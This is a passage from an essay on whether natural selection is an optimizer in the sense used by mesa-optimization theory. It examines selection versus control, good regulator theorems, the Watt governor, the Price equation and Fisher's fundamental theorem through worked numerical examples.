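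In a footnote, the paper concedes that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison would not hold up under close scrutiny. It calls the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, "to some extent, an existence proof". The analogy is reasonable because the paper is about neural networks, and the people who train them do write down an objective. But evolution can prove that one optimizer can produce another with a different objective only if evolution is itself an optimizer.

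The paper's definition of the base objective offers a possible repair. It defines this objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems", and a selection criterion doesn't have to be written anywhere. A sieve sorts gravel by size, although no part of it represents the rule "smaller than two centimetres". If we replace "explicitly represented" with "whatever criterion", evolution qualifies because it produces many variants and keeps some of them. The bottle cap still fails because it has no options to choose between. The revised definition would still refer to what happens inside a process.

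It would, however, lose much of the advantage of the original. A programmer can move a network to new surroundings and expect its stored objective to stay the same. In a population, the surroundings help to determine which variants the process keeps. On the ampicillin plate of Gross and colleagues, extra copies of *ampC* help a cell to multiply because of the drug, so removing the drug would remove that reason for keeping them. A more abstract criterion, "leaves more descendants", holds on both plates, but one has to study the new plate to find out what it favours there. An unwritten criterion is enough to classify evolution as a kind of search, but it doesn't provide a specific target that can be expected to stay the same when the surroundings change.

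### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who helped come up with the bottle cap example, thought the 2019 definition excluded too much. His essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries another. An algorithm that searches for good network settings can try millions of them and discard all but the last. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later. It can hit a small target, but the target is small only compared with other paths the missile might have taken.

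The 2019 definition covers selection but leaves out control unless the controller contains a search. Demski orders his examples by how much they resemble agents. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store their target temperature, but Demski points out that a similar device with many sensors and many ways of responding might not represent its target in any single place. He compares plants to very complex thermostats of this sort, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. A guided missile may contain a simple model of its target's location and still calculate its course from a formula, without any search. A chess program controls the course of a real game by searching through imagined ones. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the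 chess program, so a definition that starts with the chess program leaves out some agent-like systems.

He has more difficulty saying exactly what separates selection from control. The quality of the feedback doesn't distinguish them, because many search algorithms work with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. His best candidate is the difference between offline and online processes. In an offline process only the final result matters, so early failures do no harm, while in an online process every outcome along the way counts. But he offers natural selection as a counterexample, since it runs online and he regards it as obviously a selection process.

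A reader replied that this isn't at all obvious, because evolution looks like control by nearly every criterion Demski lists. Its feedback is far from perfect, each step depends heavily on earlier ones, it can't go back, and it can't reach most possible organisms. It also works directly on the world instead of on a model, and it has no final output. The reader conceded only that evolution tests a huge number of variants in parallel.

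Evolution can test many variants at once, which a missile can't do. Within one generation, variants exist side by side, and their actual reproduction determines which become common, so no one has to imagine how the others would have done. Over many generations, however, the population as a whole takes a single path, and what it can try next depends on what it has kept. Towards the end of his essay, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and both analyses seem useful for evolution. Neither analysis gives evolution a stored target. Demski says that in a selection process the function that scores the options is "explicitly given", which is true of a search algorithm but not of a population of bacteria.

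### Whether good control requires a model

A defender of internal definitions might answer that effective control requires some internal representation, so plants and populations must contain one even if nobody has found it. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove something like this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They start from Sommerhoff's account of regulation, in which disturbances act on a system, a regulator responds, and the system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which is the uncertainty about the outcome.

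Suppose the system is in state 0, 1 or 2, the regulator responds with 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is their sum, less 3 if the sum is 3 or more. A regulator that responds to 0 with 0, to 1 with 2 and to 2 with 1 always gets the outcome 0. If it sometimes responded differently to the same state, the outcome would vary and its entropy would rise. Conant and Ashby prove more generally that if an optimal regulator gives more than one response to the same state, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Discarding all but one of these responses for each state leaves an optimal regulator whose response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this simplest optimal regulator a model of the system, and conclude that the brain must model its environment.

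The theorem proves much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well, but call them unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a device that only copies its input to its output would qualify as a model. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) describes ground that slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whichever way one hits it. The simplest optimal putter then always points in the same direction, say 63 degrees. This constant response is technically a function of where the hole is, so by this definition the putter models the hole's location.

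The entropy criterion also does not specify the target. In the example with three states, a regulator that responds to 0 with 1, 1 with 0 and 2 with 2 always produces the outcome 1, and the entropy of the outcome is just as low. Conant and Ashby set such ties aside to simplify the proof. Thobani notes that a regulator could also minimize entropy by holding the outcome at a bad value. A heating system that kept a house at exactly 50 degrees would be a perfect regulator by this criterion, so even a convincing proof that the regulator contains a model would not show what it was regulating for.

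Control theorists later developed a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. It concerns a controller that has to protect something from an outside source of disturbance. In the version Thobani examines, the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The states of the controller and of the thing it protects are functions of the state of the outside source.
- Under perfect regulation, the controller's sequence of states is enough to work out where the outside source started.
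- Regulation is perfect, at least in the long run.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

Different states of the source therefore always correspond to different states of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror the source's. For example, a machine might keep a harbour basin level while the tide rises and falls outside. Once the level is perfectly steady, the machine has no errors to respond to but must still counter the tide, so it has to run through a matching cycle of its own.

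*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from Dovetail's research fellowship, separates the mathematical result, that two systems match at some level of description, from the interpretation of that match as a model. When a reader objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion, the author largely agreed, and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions. Thobani objects that a bicycle's suspension spring can satisfy the definition of a model, because each height of the ground under the wheel puts a different force on the spring and so gives it a different length. He argues that a real model has to make predictions that represent something in the surroundings, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to the two conditions for encoding a target, that a part stands for something and that the process consults it.

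Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, avoid these assumptions by letting an observer supply the model. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can interpret each state of any good regulator as a belief about its environment, with beliefs that update consistently as new inputs arrive. For example, if a heater within such a set is never on when the room is above 24 degrees, the observer can interpret the "on" state as the belief that the room is at 24 degrees or below.

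They acknowledge that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. They also say that the good set, which defines the target, isn't a physical property of the system. When a biologist applies it to an organism, it might be a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history. The theorem therefore gives every good regulator a target only because the observer has to specify one first.

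Wentworth's repaired theorem gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. It has to make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can, and information has to arrive in stages, with later information determining which of many problems it faces. For example, a gambler sees today's weather readings, has to remember as little of them as possible, and will learn only tomorrow which of many bets about the weather she must place. The least she can remember without ever betting worse is the probability of each kind of weather given the readings. These probabilities are a model of the weather, but they don't include what counts as winning, because she doesn't yet know which bet she will place.

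More recent work on AI draws a similar conclusion from an agent's competence. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, considers agents that take a goal as input and choose actions to achieve it. It assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and that the agent performs within a fixed distance of the best possible on a large and varied set of goals. The theorem is that one can then recover an accurate predictive model of the environment from the agent's choices.

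For example, an agent might be given a choice between two goals for a hundred attempts at some move: to succeed at most k times, or to succeed more than k times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, we can infer from its choices that the move works about 70 per cent of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and shows that goals made of only two alternatives are enough.

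This is the most persuasive argument for inferring a model from competence, but it requires an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. Natural selection doesn't accept goals as inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues also describe their result as using an agent's policy and its goal to identify its model. One must therefore already know the goal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be encoded inside the agent. Two agents can use the same model to pursue opposite goals. Even if a gene pool stores information about past environments, that information would not by itself be a target.

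### The Watt governor

Philosophers have had a related argument about James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that would measure the speed, compare it with a stored figure, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without those steps. Van Gelder denied that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. He argued that the arms and the engine continually affect each other, and that "represents" is too simple a description of that relationship.

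The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve responds to the speed through the angle. The physics gives him some support. When arms of length l turn steadily at ω radians per second, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies cos θ = g/(lω²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and at about 53 degrees at 70. The angle is a less accurate sign of the speed while the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind. But a thermometer also lags behind the temperature, and we still say that it represents the temperature.

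If Bechtel is right, the governor contains a part that stands for the engine's actual speed. It is harder to find a part that stands for the speed the governor is supposed to maintain. The best candidate is the rod between the arms and the valve, because an engineer can change that speed by lengthening the rod, and a rough test is to look for the smallest part that redirects the process. But the rod only passes on the arms' movement, and the governor never compares the engine's speed with the rod's length. On Cummins's strict standard, the governor executes a rule without representing it. A simple governor also does not hold the engine to one exact speed. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, so the arms must hang lower and the engine must run a little more slowly.

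## Price's general theory of selection and the Price equation

Demski's account of selection assumes a given scoring function. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, wanted a definition of selection that didn't need one. He worked it out in an essay he wrote in about 1971, *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), which appeared twenty years after his death.

### Selection without a chooser

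Price noticed that many sciences deal with selection but none had defined it in general. For example, under the right conditions, impure and irregular crystals in a solution dissolve while pure, well-formed ones grow. Teeth and jawbones last longer in the ground than other bones, so they are overrepresented among fossils. Firms fail, and words drop out of a language. Price took communication theory as his model. In 1928 the engineer Ralph Hartley had defined information in terms that were "physical as contrasted with psychological", because they ignored what messages mean, and twenty years later Claude Shannon built a mathematical theory on that definition. Price hoped that a definition of selection that left out preferences and decisions would be equally useful.

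One obstacle to a general theory of selection was that the word had two meanings. To select originally meant to pick some members out of a set because one prefers them, as a shopper picks apples. Darwin used the word differently, as Alfred Russel Wallace pointed out to him. In nature, nobody does the picking, and offspring are new individuals, not a subset of their parents. Price solved this by describing what both kinds of selection do to a population without specifying the cause. He treated selection as a transformation, whether a natural force produces it or a person does by calculating which option is best and choosing it.

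His simplest example is a row of flasks that contain solutions of different strengths, with an empty beaker beside each. Suppose there are two one-litre flasks, one with 10 grams of salt and the other with 30, so that the average is 20 grams per litre. Someone pours 100 millilitres from the weak flask into its beaker and 300 from the strong one into the other. Mixed together, the contents of the beakers would have 25 grams per litre. Each beaker is exactly as strong as its flask, so the average has risen only because more of the stronger solution was poured.

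The general definition compares a set before selection with a "corresponding set" after it, which contains one package for each original package. A later package can consist of the same material as the original, descend from it, contain copies of it or be closely related to it in some other way. It can also be empty. Selection in relation to a property is any process that produces a corresponding set in which the amounts in the packages are non-randomly related to the original values of that property. Someone who picks seven apples out of twelve produces seven full packages and five empty ones. In another example, six domestic fowl carry twelve copies of a gene, seven of them of one type. Birds with more of this type have fewer young, so it makes up only nine of the eighteen copies the six birds pass on, and its share falls from 58 to 50 per cent.

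Price's examples of selection even include Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*. The packages before selection are the sketches in an 1874 exhibition of Hartmann's work, and the corresponding packages are the bars of music, if any, that Mussorgsky wrote about each sketch. If we could measure how gloomy the sketches were, we could calculate how strongly Mussorgsky selected for gloom.

Since Price's definition covers both composers and crystals, showing that a process selects doesn't show that it optimizes. Someone might pour more from the stronger flasks just because the stronger solutions are runnier, and this would still be selection in relation to concentration. The definition excludes only chance, and Price remarks that a shopper who learned that someone had picked her "Selected Eggs" at random would insist that this was not selection.

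### Deriving the equation

Price had already published an equation that measures selection in this sense. It can compare any two corresponding sets, but it is easiest to follow with parents and offspring. The derivation here is the one that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives. We divide the parents into types, and for each type i we write:

- qᵢ for its share of the parent population;
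- zᵢ for its value of some trait;
- wᵢ for its fitness, here the average number of offspring its members actually leave;
- qᵢ′ for the share of the offspring that descend from it;
- zᵢ′ for the average trait value of those offspring;
- Δzᵢ for the difference zᵢ′ − zᵢ.

The share qᵢ′ depends on parentage, not on the offspring's own traits. A short child of tall parents therefore counts towards the tall parents' share.

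The parents' average trait is z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ means that we add up over all types. Their mean fitness is w̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ, and the offspring's average trait is Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′. The change in the average is therefore

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ.

If we replace zᵢ′ with zᵢ + Δzᵢ and collect the terms, this becomes

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ.

The first sum is the change we would see if all offspring were exactly like their parents. The second is everything else.

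A type's share grows or shrinks according to how its fitness compares with the mean, so qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. With this substitution, the first sum becomes (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄. The expression in brackets is the average of fitness times trait, minus the product of their two averages. This is the covariance of fitness and trait, Cov(w, z), which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second sum becomes Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ/w̄. Its numerator, E(wΔz), is the average over all parents of fitness times the parent-offspring difference. Multiplying everything by w̄ gives the Price equation:

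w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

To get the change itself, we divide by mean fitness. The selection term is then Cov(w, z)/w̄ and the transmission term is E(wΔz)/w̄.

For example, suppose 50 plants have deep roots, scored as 1, and 50 have shallow roots, scored as 0. In a dry year each deep-rooted plant leaves three seedlings and each shallow-rooted plant leaves one. The average trait is 0.5 and mean fitness is 2. Fitness times trait is 3 for each deep-rooted plant and 0 for each shallow-rooted plant, which averages 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. Dividing by mean fitness gives a selection term of 0.25. If all seedlings have the same root type as their parents, the average trait rises from 0.50 to 0.75, which matches the 150 deep-rooted seedlings out of 200.

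Now suppose that only 80 per cent of the deep-rooted plants' seedlings have deep roots. The parent-offspring difference is −0.2 for that type and zero for the other. E(wΔz) is half of 3 × (−0.2), or −0.3, and the transmission term is −0.15. The new average is 0.50 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.60, so 120 of the 200 seedlings have deep roots.

We can also divide the change as Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz). For these plants, this gives 0.20 for selection and −0.10 for transmission. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this version because fitness appears in only one of its terms. Frank finds both versions useful but describes a case in which Okasha's is awkward. Very sick individuals may leave no offspring but would have passed on the trait badly if they had. They contribute to E(Δz) even though every actual offspring is like its parent. The total change is 0.10 under both formulas, but how much of it we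 credit to selection depends partly on which one we use.

### A target is not among the symbols

The equation's symbols stand for traits, shares and numbers of offspring, and none stands for a state the population is heading towards. Suppose a breeder who wants deep-rooted plants keeps three seedlings from each deep-rooted parent and one from each of the others. The covariance is 0.5, as in the drought. Only the breeder has a goal, but the equation has no term for that difference. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the same form to learning algorithms.

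Animal breeders have long used a related formula, R = Sh². The selection differential S is the difference in a trait's average value between the parents a breeder uses, weighted by how much each contributes, and the whole herd. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variation that parents can pass on, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. If a farmer breeds from cattle that are 10 kilograms heavier than the herd's average, and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should be about 3 kilograms heavier. The calculation would be the same if a hard winter, rather than the farmer, had removed the lighter animals. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation by dividing each animal's trait into a part it transmits and a part it doesn't.

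The analyst also decides which trait to follow. When someone takes a book from a bookcase, Price says, the relevant property might be how informative or how entertaining it is, depending on "our purposes and interests". For the plants, we could record leaf width instead, and the equation would still hold. If we choose fitness as the trait, the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which is the starting point for Fisher's theorem about mean fitness.

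In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls fitness the "target of selection", by which he means the quantity whose covariance with a trait determines the selection term. The equation does not imply that fitness rises from one generation to the next. The claim that selection tends to maximize something needs further premises, which is why Alan Grafen used the equation as a starting point for separate proofs about optimization.

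The equation also does not specify whether to follow individuals or groups. Suppose there are two groups of ten, and some members help others but have fewer offspring as a result. In the first group, eight members help and leave three offspring each, while the other two leave four each. In the second group, two members help and leave one offspring each, while the other eight leave two each. If offspring are like their parents, the share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80 to 75 per cent in the first and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. But the overall share rises from 50 to 52 per cent, because the group with more helpers has 32 offspring and the other has only 18.

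If we treat individuals as the units, the selection term is 0.02 and the transmission term is zero. If we treat groups as the units, selection between groups contributes 0.084 and change within them contributes −0.064, which again total 0.02. Frank credits Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton with this nested use of the equation. Gardner adds that explanations of altruism by benefits to relatives and by benefits to groups describe the same total in different ways. So we can't learn from the equation whether the real target was the good of the individual or the good of the group. Anyone who thinks there is an answer has to find it in the causes of reproduction.

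### Selection of silver, selection for gold

Price makes the same point about traits with another example. Gold and silver occur together in some mineral, but only the gold is easy to see. A prospector who chooses samples by their appearance will collect a lot of silver without looking for it. Price calls the gold content a "primary selection property" and the silver content an associated one.

The philosopher Elliott Sober later gave this distinction the names that most philosophers use. In a passage from his 1984 book, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice*, he says there is selection *for* a property when having it causes success in survival and reproduction. Selection *of* a kind of object means only that the process made that kind more common. Sober illustrated this with a toy, described in *From Toys to Games*, that contains balls of different sizes and colours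 and platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy brings green balls to the bottom. There is then selection of green balls, but selection for small size.

The basic Price equation measures selection *of* a trait, which need not be selection *for* it. Suppose that out of a hundred samples, 40 contain both gold and silver, 10 only gold, 10 only silver and 40 neither. The prospector takes the 50 with gold. Forty of these contain silver, so the share with silver rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With silver as the trait, the covariance is positive and the equation correctly gives a change of 0.30. Someone who had only those figures might well conclude that the prospector was looking for silver.

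To separate the two metals, we can split the selection term with a regression, as Frank shows. A regression estimates how much fitness varies with each trait while the others stay fixed. Whether the prospector takes a sample depends only on its gold, so the regression attributes all of the increase in silver to its association with gold. This method works only if someone measured gold and some samples contain one metal without the other. Even then, a regression finds associations, and treating them as causes requires further assumptions. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) notes that Jun Otsuka and Okasha developed a causal reading of the equation using Judea Pearl's methods for calculating what would happen under an intervention.

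The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that this distinction applies to natural selection. He argued, roughly, that a person can choose balls for their size and disregard their colour because people can think about size as such, whereas natural selection has no thoughts. Sober replied that if Fodor were right, biologists who experiment to find out which traits selection favours would be on "a fool's errand", and he took this as evidence that something was wrong with Fodor's premises.

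Sober seems to be right, at least about the toy. Small balls painted red would still fall through the holes, and large green ones would stay at the top. This follows from the sizes of the holes and balls, whatever anyone thinks. The test is less useful for properties that always occur together, such as being small and being able to pass through small holes. There may be no fact about which of these selection is for. In other cases, "selection for" identifies an unwritten criterion like the sieve's.

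### What the equation takes as given

The Price equation follows from definitions, so no observation could contradict it, but this also limits what one can learn from it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to a trait of songs, defining a singer's fitness as the number of later singers he or she influences, and points out that both sides contain only quantities one could already calculate.

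The Price equation takes fitness, among other things, as given. Frank describes two ways to use the equation. We can assume fitnesses of 3 and 1 for the two kinds of plants and calculate how many seedlings of each kind there will be. Or we can count the seedlings, trace them to their parent plants and calculate the fitnesses. In the second case, saying that deep roots spread because deep-rooted plants were fitter would explain nothing, since "fitter" would just restate the count. An explanation would have to mention something else, such as how much water the roots reached.

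The equation by itself also does not predict what happens in later generations. After the dry year, 60 per cent of the plants have deep roots. If the next year is equally dry and transmission is unchanged, the figure rises to about 65 per cent. If it rains and both types leave the same number of seedlings, it falls to 48 per cent. The first year's figures are compatible with either outcome. Biologists call this a lack of dynamic sufficiency, but Frank argues that this is not a fault of the equation. A standard genetic model can follow a population over many generations because it includes assumptions about how fitness and inheritance will behave, and adding the same assumptions to the Price equation gives the same predictions.

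The original version also requires every descendant to have an ancestor in the first population. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended it to cover newcomers. If a tenth of the new plants had grown from deep-rooted seed that blew in from elsewhere, the average after the dry year would have been 0.64 instead of 0.60, and neither selection nor transmission would account for the difference.

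### Whether an identity can explain anything

In 2012, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. They said that the equation, like the remark, is always true but provides no insight. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield made a similar complaint in a 2011 book, writing that answers seem to come out of the equation like rabbits from a magician's hat.

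Frank replied that he had called the equation a "mathematical tautology" in 1995, and that this doesn't make it worthless. Much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways. For example, 1,729 can be written as 12³ + 1, which shows a property that isn't obvious from the digits. He thinks the equation has similarly shown biologists how to think about selection in groups, although he concedes that other methods could have led to the same results. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) similarly argues that a general theorem can't be expected to explain anything by itself, but can help researchers interpret their data.

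Gardner answers the football comparison well by pointing out that a child who has never seen the game needs to be told that the team with more goals wins. In his view, the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict anything. This explains how an identity can be useful, but it also concedes much of the critics' argument, because a definition of selection doesn't explain why deep roots spread.

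Van Veelen raises another objection in *The problem with the price equation* (2020). He argues that because the equation holds whatever the relation between trait and fitness, its terms often have no useful meaning. He mainly criticizes what he calls the regression form, in which the covariance is written as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. That slope can be mistaken for the effect of the trait on fitness.

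Suppose a trait can be 0, ½ or 1, and individuals with the middle value leave three offspring while the others leave one. In a population split evenly between 0 and ½, the slope is +4 and selection raises the average from 0.25 to 0.375. In a population split evenly between ½ and 1, the slope is −4 and selection lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.625. The equation gives the right change both times. But the slope has reversed even though the trait affects reproduction in exactly the same way, so the slope can't measure that effect alone. The curve w = 1 + 8z − 8z², which gives the number of offspring w for trait value z, has the same constants in both populations.

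*The Generalized Price Equation* therefore replaces the single equation with a family of equations, one for each statistical model of fitness. All are identities, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its model produced the data. Van Veelen (2025) suggests that in a suitable equation, the quantities treated as constants should stay constant when the make-up of the population changes. The curve meets this requirement, unlike the straight line.

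Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (September 2025) applies this approach to the best-known use of the equation. Hamilton's rule states that a costly act of helping can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. Many biologists regard the rule as completely general because one can define its costs and benefits as slopes in the regression form. Van Veelen agrees that this version always gives the right direction of change, but he shows that the same is true of many other rules, which have extra terms for cases where the effects of helping don't simply add up, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the standard rule. The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) quotes him as saying that the result closes the debate.

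The referees' reports, which the journal published with the article, suggest that the debate is still open. One anonymous referee wrote that the article had mistaken an exact result for a linear approximation and would not change minds. Van Veelen replied that he had never called it an approximation. He argued that the choice between exact identities has to depend on something other than exactness, such as whether their terms separate the effects of a trait from the composition of the population. Van Veelen seems to have the stronger argument, because the referee defended the equation's accuracy, which van Veelen had not disputed.

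The same referee had written that the equation defines the action of natural selection. Van Veelen objected that it shows selection even when offspring numbers differ only by chance. Suppose ten individuals carry one of two versions of a stretch of DNA that has no effect, five of each. By luck, the carriers of the first version leave six offspring and the carriers of the second leave four. The covariance is positive and the selection term is 0.1, although neither version had any advantage. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) attributes the equation's full generality to its use of realized fitness, which also includes differences due to luck. Price's verbal definition required a non-random relation, so the equation is broader than the concept he wanted it to express.

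Gardner avoids this result by using expected fitness, which makes the selection term for the useless DNA zero. But calculating expected fitness requires knowing or assuming how likely other outcomes were, and counts of parents and offspring don't provide that information. The equation can therefore distinguish selection from luck only when combined with a model of the process.

Another referee was more sympathetic to both sides. This referee thought that people who use the equation usually say they are only describing a population or rearranging formulas, which is harmless, but that they go wrong when they then talk about "benefits" and "costs", or about what a rule "predicts", as if they had established a cause. Van Veelen wasn't convinced that the harmless uses achieve much. He replied that one could remove the reference to the Price equation from the least problematic papers and nothing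 would change.

Van Veelen's reply also addressed a 2011 proposal by Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild that we think of Mother Nature as a statistician, who analyses the effects of genes by fitting straight lines and drives genetic change accordingly. He answered that Mother Nature is not a person, has no cognition and so can't analyse anything. He is surely right on the literal point. In the example with three trait values, the slopes of +4 and −4 are part of the analyst's calculation. The individuals just leave one offspring or three, and the average would change by the same amount if nobody had ever fitted a line.

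Price had become disappointed with the equation by 1973. The laboratory where he worked was producing large amounts of data on variation in human enzymes, and he wanted to test whether this variation affected survival and reproduction. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to Hamilton that August that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

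## Whether natural selection raises mean fitness

The simplest way to make natural selection an optimizer is to say that it raises a population's mean fitness. In some populations it does. In the earlier example of the dry year, when deep-rooted plants left three seedlings each and shallow-rooted plants left one, mean fitness was 2. If seedlings always have the same roots as their parents and every year is equally dry, mean fitness rises to 2.5 in the next generation and 2.8 in the one after. This follows from the Price equation with fitness as the trait. When each type breeds true and its fitness never changes, the selection term is the whole change:

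Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄,

where Var(w) is the variance in fitness, which is 1 in the first year. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness can't fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that it keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remains. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) gives a version with an extra term for mutation, which lowers mean fitness if most mutations are harmful.

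The population moves steadily up a ranking of root types that no plant stores, so it optimizes if optimization is defined by outcome. But many organisms reproduce sexually, and an organism's fitness often depends on the traits of those around it. Either of these can make mean fitness fall.

### Wright's adaptive landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a picture of selection that covers sexual populations. A gene can come in several versions, called alleles. Each point on Wright's adaptive landscape represents a possible mixture of alleles in a population, and the height at that point is the mean fitness of a population with that mixture. Selection is supposed to move the population uphill.

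Sickle-cell anaemia gives a landscape with a single hill. People have two copies of each gene. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose that 90 per cent of children with no copy survive to adulthood, along with all of those with one copy and 20 per cent of those with two. If survivors pair off at random and have equally large families, we can use survival as the measure of fitness. When a fraction q of all copies of the gene are the sickle-cell allele, mean fitness is

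w̄ = 0.9(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + 0.2q².

Mean fitness is 0.9 when the allele is absent and 0.775 when its frequency, q, is 1/2. It peaks at 0.911 when q = 1/9. A population with both alleles moves towards this peak from either side and returns to it after a disturbance, much as Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires.

Other landscapes have more than one peak. Suppose individuals with two copies of an allele have fitness 1, those with none have 0.9, and those with one have only 0.8. If the allele starts at a frequency below one third, selection removes it and the population stops on the lower peak. Wright thought that chance fluctuations could carry small populations off a lower peak. According to *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem* (2011), he spent decades refining the landscape to support this "shifting balance" theory. The statistician and geneticist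 R. A. Fisher agreed that such fluctuations happen but disagreed with Wright about their importance.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch gives four conditions under which selection raises mean fitness and every stable equilibrium is a peak of mean fitness: a single gene affects fitness, individuals mate at random, the fitness of each combination of alleles doesn't depend on how common it is, and individuals differ in fitness only because they differ in survival. If any of these conditions fails, the result no longer holds in general.

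### Moran's counterexample

In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran examined what happens when two genes affect fitness together. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three things that Moran proved about the standard model:

- Mean fitness does not depend only on how common each allele is.
- The points where the population stops changing are not, in general, peaks or other level points of mean fitness.
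- Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

A simplified example shows how mean fitness can fall. Suppose each individual has one copy of each of two genes, the first either A or a and the second either B or b. AB and ab individuals have fitness 1, while Ab and aB individuals are mismatched and have fitness 0.5. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 1. Each offspring gets each gene from one of its two parents at random. Half of all matings are between an AB and an ab, and half of the offspring of these matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness is 0.875.

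Selection has no effect in the first generation, because everyone is equally fit. In the second, selection works against the mismatched quarter, but mating produces new mismatches faster than selection removes them, and mean fitness falls again, to 0.839. It eventually settles at about 0.82. Each allele always makes up exactly half of the copies of its gene, so the population never moves on a landscape drawn over allele shares. This balance is unstable, because a small excess of A and B would grow until everyone was AB. But Birch reports that populations can also have stable equilibria away from any peak.

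Ewens (1976), in *Remarks on the Evolutionary Effect of Natural Selection*, accepted that selection does not always raise mean fitness when several genes affect fitness, but thought that it might well do so in the great majority of interesting cases. Biologists who assume, as a rule of thumb, that selection raises mean fitness may therefore often be right. They have no mathematical guarantee of this, although many of them long believed that Fisher had provided one.

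### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930), Fisher claimed that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in a closed system never decreases. Most readers, including Wright, took him to mean that a population's mean fitness always rises. East Tennessee State University's lecture notes *Adaptive Topographies* (2003) still present the theorem this way, as the force that pulls populations uphill on Wright's landscape. Moran's result refutes the theorem on this reading.

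Fisher himself rejected the reading that his theorem proves mean fitness can never fall. *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Frank and Slatkin, 1992) quotes his complaint that Wright's equation treats selection as if the average condition of the species governed it, when selection acts on individuals. Fisher measured fitness as a rate of population growth, and he pointed out that the average rate can't stay far from zero for long, because the species would either overrun the world or die out. In 1941 he constructed an example in which the mean fitness of an evolving population falls.

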